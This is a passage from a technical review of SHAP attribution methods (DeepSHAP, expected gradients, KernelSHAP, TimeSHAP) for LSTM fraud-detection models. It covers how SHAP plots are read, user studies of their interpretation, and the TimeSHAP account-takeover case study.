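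In exchange, DeepSHAP gives up the guarantee that two networks that score every history identically will get the same SHAP values, because its values depend on how each network arranges its arithmetic. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can likewise give different values for equivalent trees. Chen and colleagues suggest using DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding leads, and say that high-stakes decisions may call for slower methods run to completion, or for interpretable models. By that advice, DeepSHAP is better suited to checking which cues a fraud model has learned than to justifying a blocked account.

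### Expected gradients

The SHAP package's other method for neural networks, GradientExplainer, avoids local rules. It uses expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. A gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each input. The slope at the alert alone can mislead, because a score that has levelled off near its maximum has a slope near zero even for the inputs that raised it. An older method, integrated gradients, therefore follows a straight line from a reference case to the alert and adds up the slopes along the way. Expected gradients averages this over the background data:

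$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a case drawn from the background data $D$, and $\alpha$ is a random position on the line from the background case (0) to the alert (1). For each draw, the software builds the blended history, computes the slopes, and multiplies each slope by the alert's value minus the background value. It averages 200 draws by default, according to SHAP's documentation. One backward pass through the LSTM gives the slopes for every cell, so a long history with many features needs no more draws than a short one, although each pass takes longer.

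The values depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function get the same values. In the gate example, expected gradients gives the trace and the two gates one-third each, as the Shapley formula does. But in the example with a threshold at 1, it gives the device 1.33 and the amount 0.67, whereas the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. The slope is zero for the first third of the line and constant after that, so the two inputs share the output in proportion to their sizes. Expected gradients follows the Aumann–Shapley value, a version in which players can join a little at a time. The two versions generally differ for a curved function, and drawing more samples won't remove the difference.

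Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error, but with a finite number, the values only approximately add up to the difference between the score and the base value. GradientExplainer has no setting that checks the sum, though it can return the variance of its estimates.

The straight line also passes through inputs that make little sense. Halfway between a familiar device and a new one, $N_2$ is 0.5. A blend of two raw device identifiers means nothing, and the network can't compute a slope for an identifier. In PyTorch, a user can instead explain the input to an inner layer, such as the one that receives the list of numbers the network has learned for each device, and add up the results for that device. Bento and colleagues also object that methods working back through a recurrent network are exposed to vanishing gradients. If the slope for an old event is close to zero along the whole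 line, the event gets almost no credit. That is accurate if the score ignores the event, but a score that changes in one sharp step can also have a slope near zero at most of the sampled positions.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures of whether a method finds the inputs that matter to a model. Expected gradients did better on 17, usually by a small margin. On the first measure, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667 and plain gradients 0.096. The results support averaging over a background, but they are not direct evidence about LSTMs because the data were synthetic and had no time order.

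### LSTM support in the SHAP package

DeepExplainer may not run on an LSTM. SHAP's documentation includes an example, *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification*, in which DeepExplainer explains an LSTM's classifications of film reviews against 100 background reviews, but the printed output comes from an old version of Keras. TensorFlow 2 normally executes operations immediately instead of first building a graph of them, and DeepExplainer then fails to record the operations inside a recurrent layer. A post on Google's developer forum, *AttributeError*, shows the resulting crash with SHAP 0.44.1 and TensorFlow 2.10, for an LSTM that takes 90 steps of eight features.

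A contributor drafted a fix in SHAP's pull request *WIP: Fix tf lstm*. The draft could process LSTM and GRU layers in networks where each layer feeds only the next. Whether the SHAP values added up to the model's score still depended heavily on the input, and one tester got all-zero gradients, which made every SHAP value zero. The contributor traced the zeros to TensorFlow, which wrapped the layer's operations in a single call, hiding them. The draft was still unmerged in June 2024. SHAP's release notes from version 0.44 to version 0.52, in May 2026, and for the 0.53 release candidate list no fix for LSTM layers.

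The sum check is the main protection against such faults. DeepExplainer raises an error if the SHAP values don't add up as they should. Version 0.43 added this check for PyTorch models and turned it on by default, according to SHAP's *Releases* page. A failure often means the software has mishandled some operation in the network. Setting `check_additivity=False` removes the error message but doesn't correct the values.

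DeepSHAP's rules preserve the total at every step, so its attributions can pass the check without matching the Shapley values. In the gate example, shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter would pass, and so would one-third each. A better test is to compute the Shapley values from every coalition for a few short histories and compare them with DeepSHAP's attributions.

### KernelSHAP on a flattened history

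KernelSHAP avoids these software problems, but it requires one row of inputs per case. The usual workaround is to flatten the history into a single row, with one column per cell, and wrap the model in a function that reshapes the row into a sequence before scoring it.

If each cell is a separate input, a history of 50 events with 40 features has 2,000 inputs. By default, KernelExplainer would sample 6,048 coalitions of these inputs, a tiny fraction of the $2^{2000}$ possible. With 100 background histories, the model would have to score 604,800 altered sequences to explain one alert. KernelExplainer would also keep only ten inputs in the final fit by default, setting at least 1,990 of the 2,000 SHAP values to zero.

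Flattening also discards the links between columns, so KernelSHAP treats the amounts at events 12 and 13 as unrelated inputs. It fills an absent cell with the value at the same position in another customer's history. If the kept cells describe a login and the filler comes from a payment, the LSTM receives a login with an amount attached. Histories of different lengths need padding, and the team has to align them at the latest event so that the last column always refers to the current payment. The regression still returns SHAP values, but with so many cells and so few coalitions, much of what it returns may be noise.

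### TimeSHAP

TimeSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression but switches different parts of the input on and off. Let $X$ be the customer's history, a grid with $d$ feature rows and $l$ event columns. A second grid $B$ of the same shape holds the values that replace absent inputs. Each row of $B$ repeats that feature's average in the training data, so every column is the same average event.

A coalition is a list $z$ of ones and zeros, where 1 means kept. Let $D_z$ be the square matrix with $z$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. To explain features, $z$ has $d$ entries and the model scores

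$$h^{\text{feature}}(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)\,B.$$

To explain events, $z$ has $l$ entries and the model scores

$$h^{\text{event}}(z) = X D_z + B\,(I - D_z).$$

Multiplying by $D_z$ on the left keeps or clears whole rows, and multiplying on the right keeps or clears whole columns. In the two-event example, with device newness in the top row, the amount in the bottom row and zeros for the background, the alert and its two altered versions are

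$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{device absent: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{login absent: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the device row is absent, both the login and the payment appear to come from a familiar device, but when the login is absent, the payment still appears to come from a new one. The regression then fits one coefficient per row or per column.

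Using a single history for $B$ saves a lot of time because each coalition needs only one score instead of an average over many background cases. However, Chen and colleagues rejected this shortcut for nonlinear models. Suppose that 10% of background histories had all three warning signs and the rest had none. The average score would be −4.50, but the average history, in which each input is 0.1, would score −4.80 because the product of the three inputs is only 0.001. A history of identical average events is also unlike any real customer's history, and a more realistic replacement would change the SHAP values.

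#### Pruning old events

With one input per event, a history of 139 events has $2^{139}$ coalitions. TimeSHAP reduces the number by merging old events into a single input. It begins at the recent end and splits the history in two, an old block and a recent block. With two players there are only four coalitions, so the old block's Shapley value is exact:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{recent})\bigr].$$

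If the size of $w_{\text{old}}$ is below a tolerance $\eta$, the search stops and the old block becomes one input. Otherwise the boundary moves back by one event and the calculation repeats. The scores for the full history and the empty one don't change between steps, so each step needs only two new scores. The regression then runs on the recent events and the old block.

Bento and colleagues tested this on 1,000 histories that Feedzai's takeover model had flagged, sampling up to 32,000 coalitions for each. That is enough to cover every coalition for histories of up to about 15 events. The lengths below count a merged block as one event. The last column gives the relative standard deviation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the SHAP values over ten runs.

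| Tolerance $\eta$ | Median length | Mean length | Longest | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 182.1 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 69.0 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 50.0 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 32.9 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 19.7 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Bento and colleagues set the limit at 0.025, so the merged events can contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to a score between 0 and 1. The median history shrank to about a tenth of its length. Original length was a poor predictor of how many events remained. For example, one history of 47 events kept its last 11, and one of 286 kept its last 9.

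Without pruning, the SHAP values varied between runs by more than their own size, so an event-level explanation of a long history was close to useless. At the chosen tolerance, the variation was still about as large as the mean, with a ratio of 0.98. Dividing by the mean inflates this ratio for events whose SHAP values are near zero, so the leading events may vary less. The remaining noise should come from the longest 42% of histories, since the shorter ones are calculated exactly and give the same result every time. For those longer histories, a team would do well to run TimeSHAP several times before showing an analyst a ranking of events.

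The stopping rule uses the old block's total, so it can miss events whose effects cancel out. If an old change of device raised the score by 0.10 and a long record of secure logins lowered it by 0.09, the block would total 0.01, and TimeSHAP would merge both. The method also relies on the score depending mostly on recent events. That held for many of Feedzai's histories, but at least one still had 1,130 events after pruning.

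#### Grouping cells

Cells are harder still, because there are $d \times l$ of them. TimeSHAP first prunes the history and computes the event and feature values. It marks the events and features whose values exceed a threshold $\theta$ in size, which Bento and colleagues set at 0.1. Each cell where a marked event meets a marked feature becomes an input of its own. The other cells of each marked event form one group, as do the other cells of each marked feature. The pruned events make up another group, and everything left over makes up the last. With $E$ marked events and $F$ marked features, the number of inputs is

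$$EF + E + F + 2.$$

Bento and colleagues give an example with 60 events and 10 features per event, or 600 cells. Pruning merges the first 53 events, and two of the remaining events and three features pass the threshold. This reduces the 600 cells to 13 inputs, which form 8,192 coalitions, few enough to score every coalition.

The grouping is based on the assumption that the most important cells lie where the important rows and columns cross. This assumption can fail when cells in the same event offset each other. For example, if an unusual location and a strong login token push the score in opposite directions, the event's total may fall below the threshold, and then neither cell will appear separately.

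#### Running it on an LSTM

Feedzai's open-source code runs the model through a function that takes a batch of sequences and returns a score for each, so it works on LSTMs that DeepExplainer can't process. It has tutorials for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The function can also return the model's hidden state, which for an LSTM includes the memory, and Feedzai strongly recommends this for speed. In the event calculation, a merged block is either present or absent as a whole, so the LSTM can be in only two states at the end of the block. The software can compute these states once and start every coalition from one of them.

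### Why feature, event and cell values don't add up to one another

In the two-event example, the SHAP values of the cells in a row don't add up to the feature's SHAP value. When each cell is a separate input, the device at the login gets 2, the device at the payment gets 1, the payment's amount gets 2, and the login's empty amount cell gets 0.

| | Sum of its cells' values | Value when it is an input itself |
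|---|---|---|
| Device newness, both events | 3 | 2.5 |
| Amount, both events | 2 | 2.5 |
| Login, both features | 2 | 2.5 |
| Payment, both features | 3 | 2.5 |

Every set of values adds up to 5, the difference between the background score and the alert's score. The sets differ because they divide the term $3N_1N_2A_2$ differently. When cells are the inputs, three cells share the term and get 1 each, so the device row gets a total of 2. When features are the inputs, the device row and the amount row share it and get 1.5 each. A feature coalition can't contain the device at the login without the device at the payment, so the feature calculation never scores the combinations that separate them, which the cell calculation depends on.

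With a fixed background history, the totals agree if the model's output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one or two cells. They can differ when three or more cells interact, and an LSTM's repeated multiplications create many such interactions. TimeSHAP's grouped cells are a third set of players, so their values need not match those of either other set.

DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer give a value for every cell, and teams commonly add these up over time to rank features. These sums can differ from TimeSHAP's feature values even when both are computed correctly. In the example, adding up cells ranks the device above the amount, while treating each feature as one input ranks them equally. A report on an alert should therefore state which units the calculation used, and an analyst shouldn't read the cell values as a breakdown of the feature chart beside them.

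### Later methods for sequences

In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) make the choice of units explicit by fixing groups of inputs before computing any attributions. They list six earlier systems that instead computed attributions for small units and combined them afterwards. Their method identifies which parts of an industrial system lie behind an alarm, and they tested it with an LSTM on data from a water-treatment plant. A group can be a time step, one sensor over the whole window, or several sensors that belong to the same process. TimeSHAP already has counterparts to the first two. The third kind of group would let a fraud team treat the IP address, device and location as a single input describing where the customer seems to be, and compute one SHAP value for it directly.

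*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) makes every cell a separate input instead of grouping cells. The method starts with all cells absent, restores them one at a time in a random order, and then repeats this in the reverse order. Each pass takes one more model run than there are cells, and the values always add up to the right total, however few orders are used. For a weather dataset with 24 time steps and 14 features, the 336 cells and the default of 32 pairs of orders require 21,568 model runs per window. That is feasible, but a bank history with 2,000 cells would need about 128,000.

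*TempShap* also explains the accuracy of a forecast rather than the forecast itself. Its value function is the negative squared error, so a positive value means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. For a fraud model, such values would show which parts of a history helped the model to be right, but computing them would require the true outcome, which isn't known when an analyst opens the alert. The experiments covered weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate forecasts, with LSTMs among the models. The importance of time steps did not follow recency consistently across the types of model, which is a reason to test TimeSHAP's pruning on each new fraud model before relying on it.

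## How summary, bar and single-case plots are read

Most people see SHAP values in plots. The SHAP package's waterfall plot explains a single case, and its beeswarm and bar plots summarise many cases. All three plots need one SHAP value per feature for each case, so a team with an LSTM has to reduce each customer's grid of SHAP values by time step and feature to a single row before plotting.

### The waterfall plot

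The horizontal axis of a waterfall plot is the model's output, which for an XGBoost classifier means log-odds unless the user changes it. The plot starts at the base value at the bottom. Each row moves the running total right with a red bar or left with a blue one, until the top row reaches the model's score for the case. The length of a bar is the feature's SHAP value, and grey text beside the feature's name gives its value in this case.

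For the earlier payment with a large amount and a new device, the plot would start at −4 and reach 0 through two red bars, each of length 2. This means that the payment scored 4 log-odds above the background payment, and that the Shapley formula assigns half of that difference to the device.

Bars of equal length represent equal changes in log-odds, not in probability. In this plot, the lower bar adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of fraud and the upper bar adds 38. Swapping the two rows would swap these figures, so neither figure can be attributed to the amount or the device alone. A third bar of the same length would raise the probability of fraud to 88.1%.

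The rows run from the largest SHAP value at the top to the smallest at the bottom. According to SHAP's reference page, the plot has at most ten rows by default and groups the smallest features in the last one. With Uddin's 445 columns, the plot would show nine named features and group the other 436 in one row. The grouped bar shows the sum of their contributions, so it can be short even when there are many small ones, because positive and negative contributions cancel.

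A bar's colour shows whether a feature's value raised (red) or lowered (blue) the prediction, but readers often mistake it for a guide to how the feature should change. SHAP's documentation has an example from a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of $2,174 gets a long blue bar. Because the plot contains only that person's value, it can't show whether every capital gain lowers the prediction, or whether a larger one would lower it more. A plot of many people shows that small gains lower the prediction more than no gain. Likewise, a red bar for a $900 payment doesn't show whether $500 or $2,000 would have scored lower.

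In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could pick out the most important features from a SHAP plot of one applicant and tell which had lowered the score. But four also mistakenly treated the sign and size of a contribution as evidence of what would happen if the feature changed. One of them reasoned that three features with negative contributions must have low values, and that the applicant should raise them.

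### The beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot, also called a summary plot, has a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each case. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, the dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value and its colour shows the feature's value in that case, from blue for low to red for high. The row is thicker where many cases have similar SHAP values, because their dots pile up.

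Suppose the row for "minutes since the last password reset" has a thick cluster near zero and a thin tail of blue dots far to the right. This means the feature hardly affected the model's scores for most payments, but pushed the scores strongly towards fraud for a few payments made soon after a reset.

#### Spread as a sign of interactions

The thickness of a row in a beeswarm plot shows only how many cases have similar SHAP values. Interactions appear as horizontal spread among dots of one colour, because these are cases with similar feature values but different SHAP values. They are easier to see in a scatter plot with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, where they appear as vertical spread at a single feature value.

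If the score is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, then a feature's marginal SHAP value depends only on its own value. All payments of the same amount would sit at the same height, so vertical spread among them indicates an interaction. In the two-input model, a large payment from a familiar device sits at 1 and a large payment from a new device at 2, and colouring the dots by device would separate them. In the income-model example on SHAP's *scatter plot* page, 20-year-olds with more education get a lower prediction than those with less, so the effect of age depends on education.

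Spread can have other causes. KernelSHAP's sampling error scatters the dots even when the model has no interactions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can also give two payments of the same amount different SHAP values under an additive model, because the training counts it uses depend on the other features in the tree. A model that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probability, so a plot in probabilities will show spread that disappears in log-odds. An analyst should check the algorithm's setting and the units before reporting an interaction.

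#### Colour and the response to a change

The dots in a beeswarm are different payments, which vary in device, merchant and time of day as well as amount. A row that runs from blue on the left to red on the right is therefore not a dose-response curve, which would show how the model's score changes as one payment's amount varies and everything else stays fixed.

The distance between two dots can also differ from how much the score would change if the feature changed. In the two-input model, the dots for the suspicious payment's amount and an ordinary payment's amount are 2 apart, but changing the amount would change the score by 3. Individual conditional expectation plots, which Xuan and colleagues also showed to their participants, draw the response curve directly by rerunning the model with different values of one feature. Even that curve describes only the model, so a claim about what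 causes fraud would also need a causal model.

### The bar plot

The bar plot reduces each row of the beeswarm to one number. According to SHAP's *bar plot* page, the length of a bar is the mean absolute SHAP value, or the average distance of the feature's dots from zero. A bar of 0.4 over 20,000 payments means that the feature's SHAP values averaged 0.4 log-odds, ignoring sign. The same function draws signed bars for a single case, so readers need to know which version they are looking at.

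When a chart doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction, readers often infer it anyway. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood feature-importance charts better than most other kinds of explanation, but they also drew wrong conclusions from them about the direction of a feature's effect on a particular prediction, which the charts did not show.

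A feature can have a long bar without pushing the score in any overall direction. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds when a payment is much smaller or much larger than the customer's usual amount, and subtracts 1 when it is ordinary. If half of all payments are ordinary, a quarter small and a quarter large, the SHAP values are +1 and −1 in equal numbers. The bar has length 1, the signed mean is zero, and a straight line fitted to the scores would be flat. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a squared term can give a feature arbitrarily large SHAP importance with no linear direction. They suggest printing a direction and its uncertainty beside each importance figure. Averaging the signed values wouldn't reveal a direction, because in an additive model they average to zero for every feature when the explained cases are also the background.

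Bar length can also mislead. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants complained that the scale changed from one SHAP plot to the next. The study also found that SHAP draws long bars even when every contribution is small, so a reader who skips the axis may think all the features matter a great deal.

#### Contribution to the score, not to accuracy

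A bar plot does not use fraud labels, so it cannot measure how much a feature improves the model's predictions. If a model picked up an accidental pattern in training and added 1 to the log-odds for odd-numbered transactions and subtracted 1 for even-numbered ones, the transaction number would get a bar of length 1 even though it made the model worse.

A column can also have a long bar even if the model could do without it. SHAP's documentation defines two features as redundant if a model could use either and be equally accurate, and the package can group such features in the bar plot. To find them, it trains a small XGBoost model for every pair of columns. In the income data, only relationship and marital status pass the default cutoff of 50% redundancy. For Uddin's 445 columns, the package would have to train 98,790 models. A team deciding whether to keep a column would do better to remove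 it, retrain the model and compare the results on held-out payments.

### What the average hides

Fraud is rare, and so are some of its signs, so a mean over all payments gives those signs little weight. In the example below, a model scores 10,000 payments and raises 50 alerts, 40 of which follow a recent password reset. The background payments have no recent reset.

| Feature | Size of its SHAP values | Mean over all payments | Mean over alerts |
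|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the payment | 0.1 on every payment | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Password reset in the last hour | 3 on 1% of payments, 0 on the rest | 0.03 | 2.40 |

The usual bar plot would put the hour of the payment far above the reset, although the reset drives most of the alerts. By default, the beeswarm orders features by the same mean and displays only the top ten, so in a model with many features the reset might not appear at all.

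SHAP's documentation suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead. In the income data, age has the largest mean, but capital gain has the largest single SHAP value. Because the maximum can come from one unusual case, the documentation also offers sorting by the 95th percentile, which again puts capital gain first. That percentile is too low for fraud, because the reset's SHAP value is zero on 99% of payments and so its 95th percentile is zero.

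Plotting the flagged cases separately is more dependable, and the bar plot can show a set of bars for each group. The bars for alerts will tend to be longer because the team selected those payments for their high scores, so it is more useful to compare the order of the features than the lengths of the bars. Once investigators have closed the cases, the team can also separate real frauds from false alarms and look for features that raise scores mostly in the false alarms.

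### Plotting a sequence

For an LSTM, each feature has a SHAP value at every event in the sequence. The analyst has to combine these values before drawing any of these plots, and the method of combining them can change the ranking. Suppose an unfamiliar location adds 0.8 to the score at a login, and the location at a later payment subtracts 0.8. The two SHAP values sum to 0, so location disappears from the plot, but their absolute values sum to 1.6, which might put it at the top.

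The signed sum suits a waterfall plot, because the bars must lead from the base value to the score. The absolute sum shows that location mattered at individual events, but it grows with the length of the history. Fifty events with absolute SHAP values of 0.02 add up to 1.0, even if those values are mostly noise. A ranking by absolute sums will therefore favour features that are active at every event, and customers with long histories will dominate it. For a single alert, plotting location's SHAP values event by event avoids choosing between the two sums.

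Colour is harder to interpret in a beeswarm of a sequence model because each dot needs one feature value, but a customer with fifty events has fifty amounts. The team might use the latest amount or the average, and the colour pattern could differ between them. Event-level plots from TimeSHAP also need care because, after Bento and colleagues' pruning, one bar may stand for a hundred logins and payments while the bar next to it stands for a single event.

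### How people read the plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of these plots, tested data scientists, who might be expected to read them well. The researchers first interviewed six practitioners about common problems with data and models. They then planted such problems in a dataset on income and watched 11 data scientists explore it. Five used SHAP with boosted trees, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), a simpler model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

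For one of the planted errors, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38. The plots showed the resulting jump in predictions at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user asked whether they needed calipers to read a force plot, which lays a waterfall plot's bars end to end in one strip.

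The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, 97 of whom used SHAP. All had access to a tutorial. When asked what the score axis meant on a plot of a single case, 5.6% described it accurately and 16.4% partly accurately. Another 23.4% only repeated the axis title, and 54.6% got it wrong, often by mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. For plots that summarised many cases, 1.9% gave an accurate description. These percentages combine SHAP and GAM users. They may also understate what people knew, since someone taking a 44-minute survey might copy an axis title to save time, but that can't explain the wrong answers. SHAP users also did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about reading the plots.

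The researchers showed about half of the participants plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated the explanations as equally reasonable and the model as equally ready to use. Those with more experience of machine learning were more reluctant to deploy it.

Data scientists also pay more attention to the order of the features than to the numbers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 of them, who relied mainly on the top features, their order and their signs to judge whether two explanations disagreed. Such readers would see no conflict between the path-dependent and interventional values in the earlier tree example, since both rank the device first.

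#### Newer studies

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six kinds of plot with 438 participants, most of them not experts. They used the same feature order and contribution values in every plot, so that any differences in scores would come from the drawing. Participants had to identify the model's decision, the strongest feature and the features pushing towards each outcome. SHAP's waterfall plot scored 39.7 and its force plot 38.7, close to the top score of 41.2 for LIME's bar chart. Plots that left readers to infer the contributions scored about 23. SHAP's plots therefore convey their contents reasonably well. But how well people thought they understood the plots correlated only weakly with their scores (r = 0.33). The corresponding correlation among Kaur and colleagues' data scientists was 0.49.

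Xuan and colleagues tested separately whether people could read a plot and whether they recognised its limits. In their online experiment with 316 people, 158 saw SHAP plots for credit applicants. Some questions could be answered from the plot, such as which factors mattered most. For others, such as whether a higher value would raise the score, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

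| What participants had before the test | Correct on what the plot shows | Correct on what it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The plot and a short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Also a chatbot that explained the plot's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Also a chatbot that explained the limits and supplied a suitable plot | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Participants took the test without the chatbots, so they had to remember what they had learned. They did better on the questions that the plot could answer, which suggests that they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Even after using the most helpful chatbot, participants claimed more than the plot could support in about a third of the answers. Across SHAP and the other type of plot tested, more than three-quarters of the questions participants asked the chatbots could not be answered from the plot in front of them. With SHAP, the most common of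 these were about what the applicant should change.

Replacing the plot with text may help. In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), people who read a written account of the SHAP values did much better than people with plots on a question about how the model had reached its decision. Spending longer on a plot did not significantly improve accuracy. But some respondents preferred the plots and found them quicker to use. In *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs*, Chatzimiltis, Shojafar and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn the SHAP values of an LSTM attack detector into text for network operators. Readers of such text don't have to interpret axes and colours, but the text can still contain a misreading, such as advice that a customer should raise every feature with a negative value.

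Opinions also differ on whether such plots suit the people affected by a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Two thought SHAP explanations might mislead, and others found the plot confusing. Some nevertheless thought it would help customers contest a decision by showing them what to ask about. None of these studies tested fraud analysts, who know the features far better than the public but may know less about SHAP than data scientists.

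## The view that SHAP is a useful tool for fraud teams

Supporters of SHAP in fraud work value it as a guide to what to investigate first. A data scientist who sees an unexpectedly large attribution opens the raw data or runs another test, and an analyst who sees one checks that part of the payment first. Both base their conclusions on what they find there, not on the SHAP value, so a wrong lead wastes only a few minutes. Small differences between SHAP methods hardly matter on this view, as long as each method leads the analyst to the same feature.

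Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give a more general defence. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Every explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so a critic can always construct a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more productive to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and kind of input. They were writing about models that process language, but their argument doesn't depend on the type of model.

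Fraud teams already use SHAP. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. It computes 280 SHAP values for each flagged customer, and a language model turns the ten largest into a short text for the analysts who triage the alerts. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends SHAP for every scored transaction, mainly as a record for developers and auditors. For analyst review and customer disputes, it prefers counterfactuals, which show what change would have let the payment through. The paper rated the methods against a list of criteria without having analysts try them, but its recommendation raises the possibility that SHAP is more useful to a model's developers than to the analysts who review its alerts.

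### The account-takeover case study

The builders' main evidence for a sequential model is the case study that Bento and colleagues published with TimeSHAP. The model contains a GRU, which is similar to an LSTM, followed by a small classifier. The data held about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% were logins, 20% were payments and 10% were "enrollments" (changes to account settings, such as a new password or device). The model scores only the payments. On the test data, it caught 79.9% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89% of the genuine cases.

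The researchers explained the first flag in every history where the model had flagged a payment. On average, the flagged payment had a SHAP value of 0.28, or 41% of the score. Each of the four events before it averaged between 0.03 and 0.13. Events further back averaged about zero, although some histories had large values as far back as 20 events. The event immediately before the payment averaged 0.06, less than its neighbours, because it was often a routine login. These shares depend on TimeSHAP's use of average events as the background.

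#### A takeover that began four events earlier

One of the two alerts that the researchers discuss in detail had a history of 286 events and a score of 0.84. SHAP assigned nearly all of the credit for that score to events before the payment that the model was scoring.

| Position | Event | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | Settings change | 0.48 |
| −3 | Login | 0.049 |
| −2 | Payment | 0.089 |
| −1 | Payment | 0.24 |
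| 0 | Payment being scored | 0.001 |

Fraud analysts know this takeover pattern: a settings change, a login and then payments. In the raw data, the settings change also came from a location new to the customer. The attributions were a useful lead because an analyst who examined only the latest payment might have found little wrong with it.

Bento and colleagues also infer from the value of 0.001 that the model already had enough information to recognise the takeover before the latest payment. This is reasonable, but the value could also be near zero because the payment raises the score in some coalitions and lowers it in others. The model scores every payment, so checking its score for the payment at −1 would test the claim directly.

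The cell values are harder to use. The largest, 0.274, is for the transaction type at the settings change. Transaction type applies only to payments, so the field presumably holds a blank or a filler code here, and the value probably reflects the fact that the event was not a payment. The event type carries the same information but received 0.091. Event −4 was a good lead, but an analyst would reasonably be confused to read that the most suspicious thing about the account was the "transaction type" of a password change.

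The other alert had 47 events and a score of 0.57. The payment being scored had an attribution of 0.36, and a payment four events earlier had 0.17. In a grid of more than 2,000 cells, the unusually high amount of the latest payment alone accounted for 0.21. A feature of the IP address also ranked high, although its value looked ordinary and was common in the data. The address turned out to belong to a cloud hosting provider, which fraud experts confirmed was suspicious. This may be the study's best example of a useful attribution, since nobody would have picked out that value by eye.

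#### What SHAP suggested and what other checks confirmed

The client's age had an average SHAP value of 0.090, third behind the transaction type (0.29) and the event type (0.092). This shows that age moved the model's scores, but not that the model treated older clients unfairly, because older people are also more often victims of this kind of fraud. The researchers therefore ran a bias audit and found a higher rate of false positives among older clients. They don't report the size of the gap.

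SHAP prompted the audit, which established the disparity. A bias audit needs the model's decisions, the true outcomes and the clients' ages, so a team that ran one routinely would have found the same gap without SHAP. A low attribution for age would not have ruled out a disparity, because the model could pick up age indirectly from other features. Together, the SHAP and audit results don't establish whether the age feature caused the extra false positives. To find out, the team would have to retrain the model without that feature and repeat the audit.

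Two other features had SHAP values of zero in every history. Bento and colleagues considered whether the model ignored these features or their values matched the background. In the raw data, each feature had the same value throughout. Replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, so the SHAP value had to be zero whatever the model had learned. This fault in the data was worth finding, but counting the distinct values in each column would also have found it in seconds.

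The modest claim about debugging is reasonably well supported, but the argument that a wrong lead does little harm covers only the leads that SHAP produces. If a faulty feature gets a small attribution, nobody looks at it, and the missed fault can do a lot of harm. The case study reports the faults that TimeSHAP helped to find, so we can't tell from it how many were missed.

### Trials of analysts' decisions

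Researchers have tested several times whether SHAP helps the people who review alerts. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 participants, mostly students and none of them fraud analysts, to judge whether a model's alerts about income and school grades were correct. In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten alerts before and after seeing the SHAP values. Their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after, and a further test indicated that any true difference was smaller than five percentage points.

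SHAP can direct people's attention, as its defenders say, without improving their judgement. In the second experiment, participants wrote down their reasons, and the SHAP values clearly influenced what they noticed. For one alert, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the student's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. Yet the people who saw SHAP values did not make significantly better decisions.

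#### The first trial with fraud analysts

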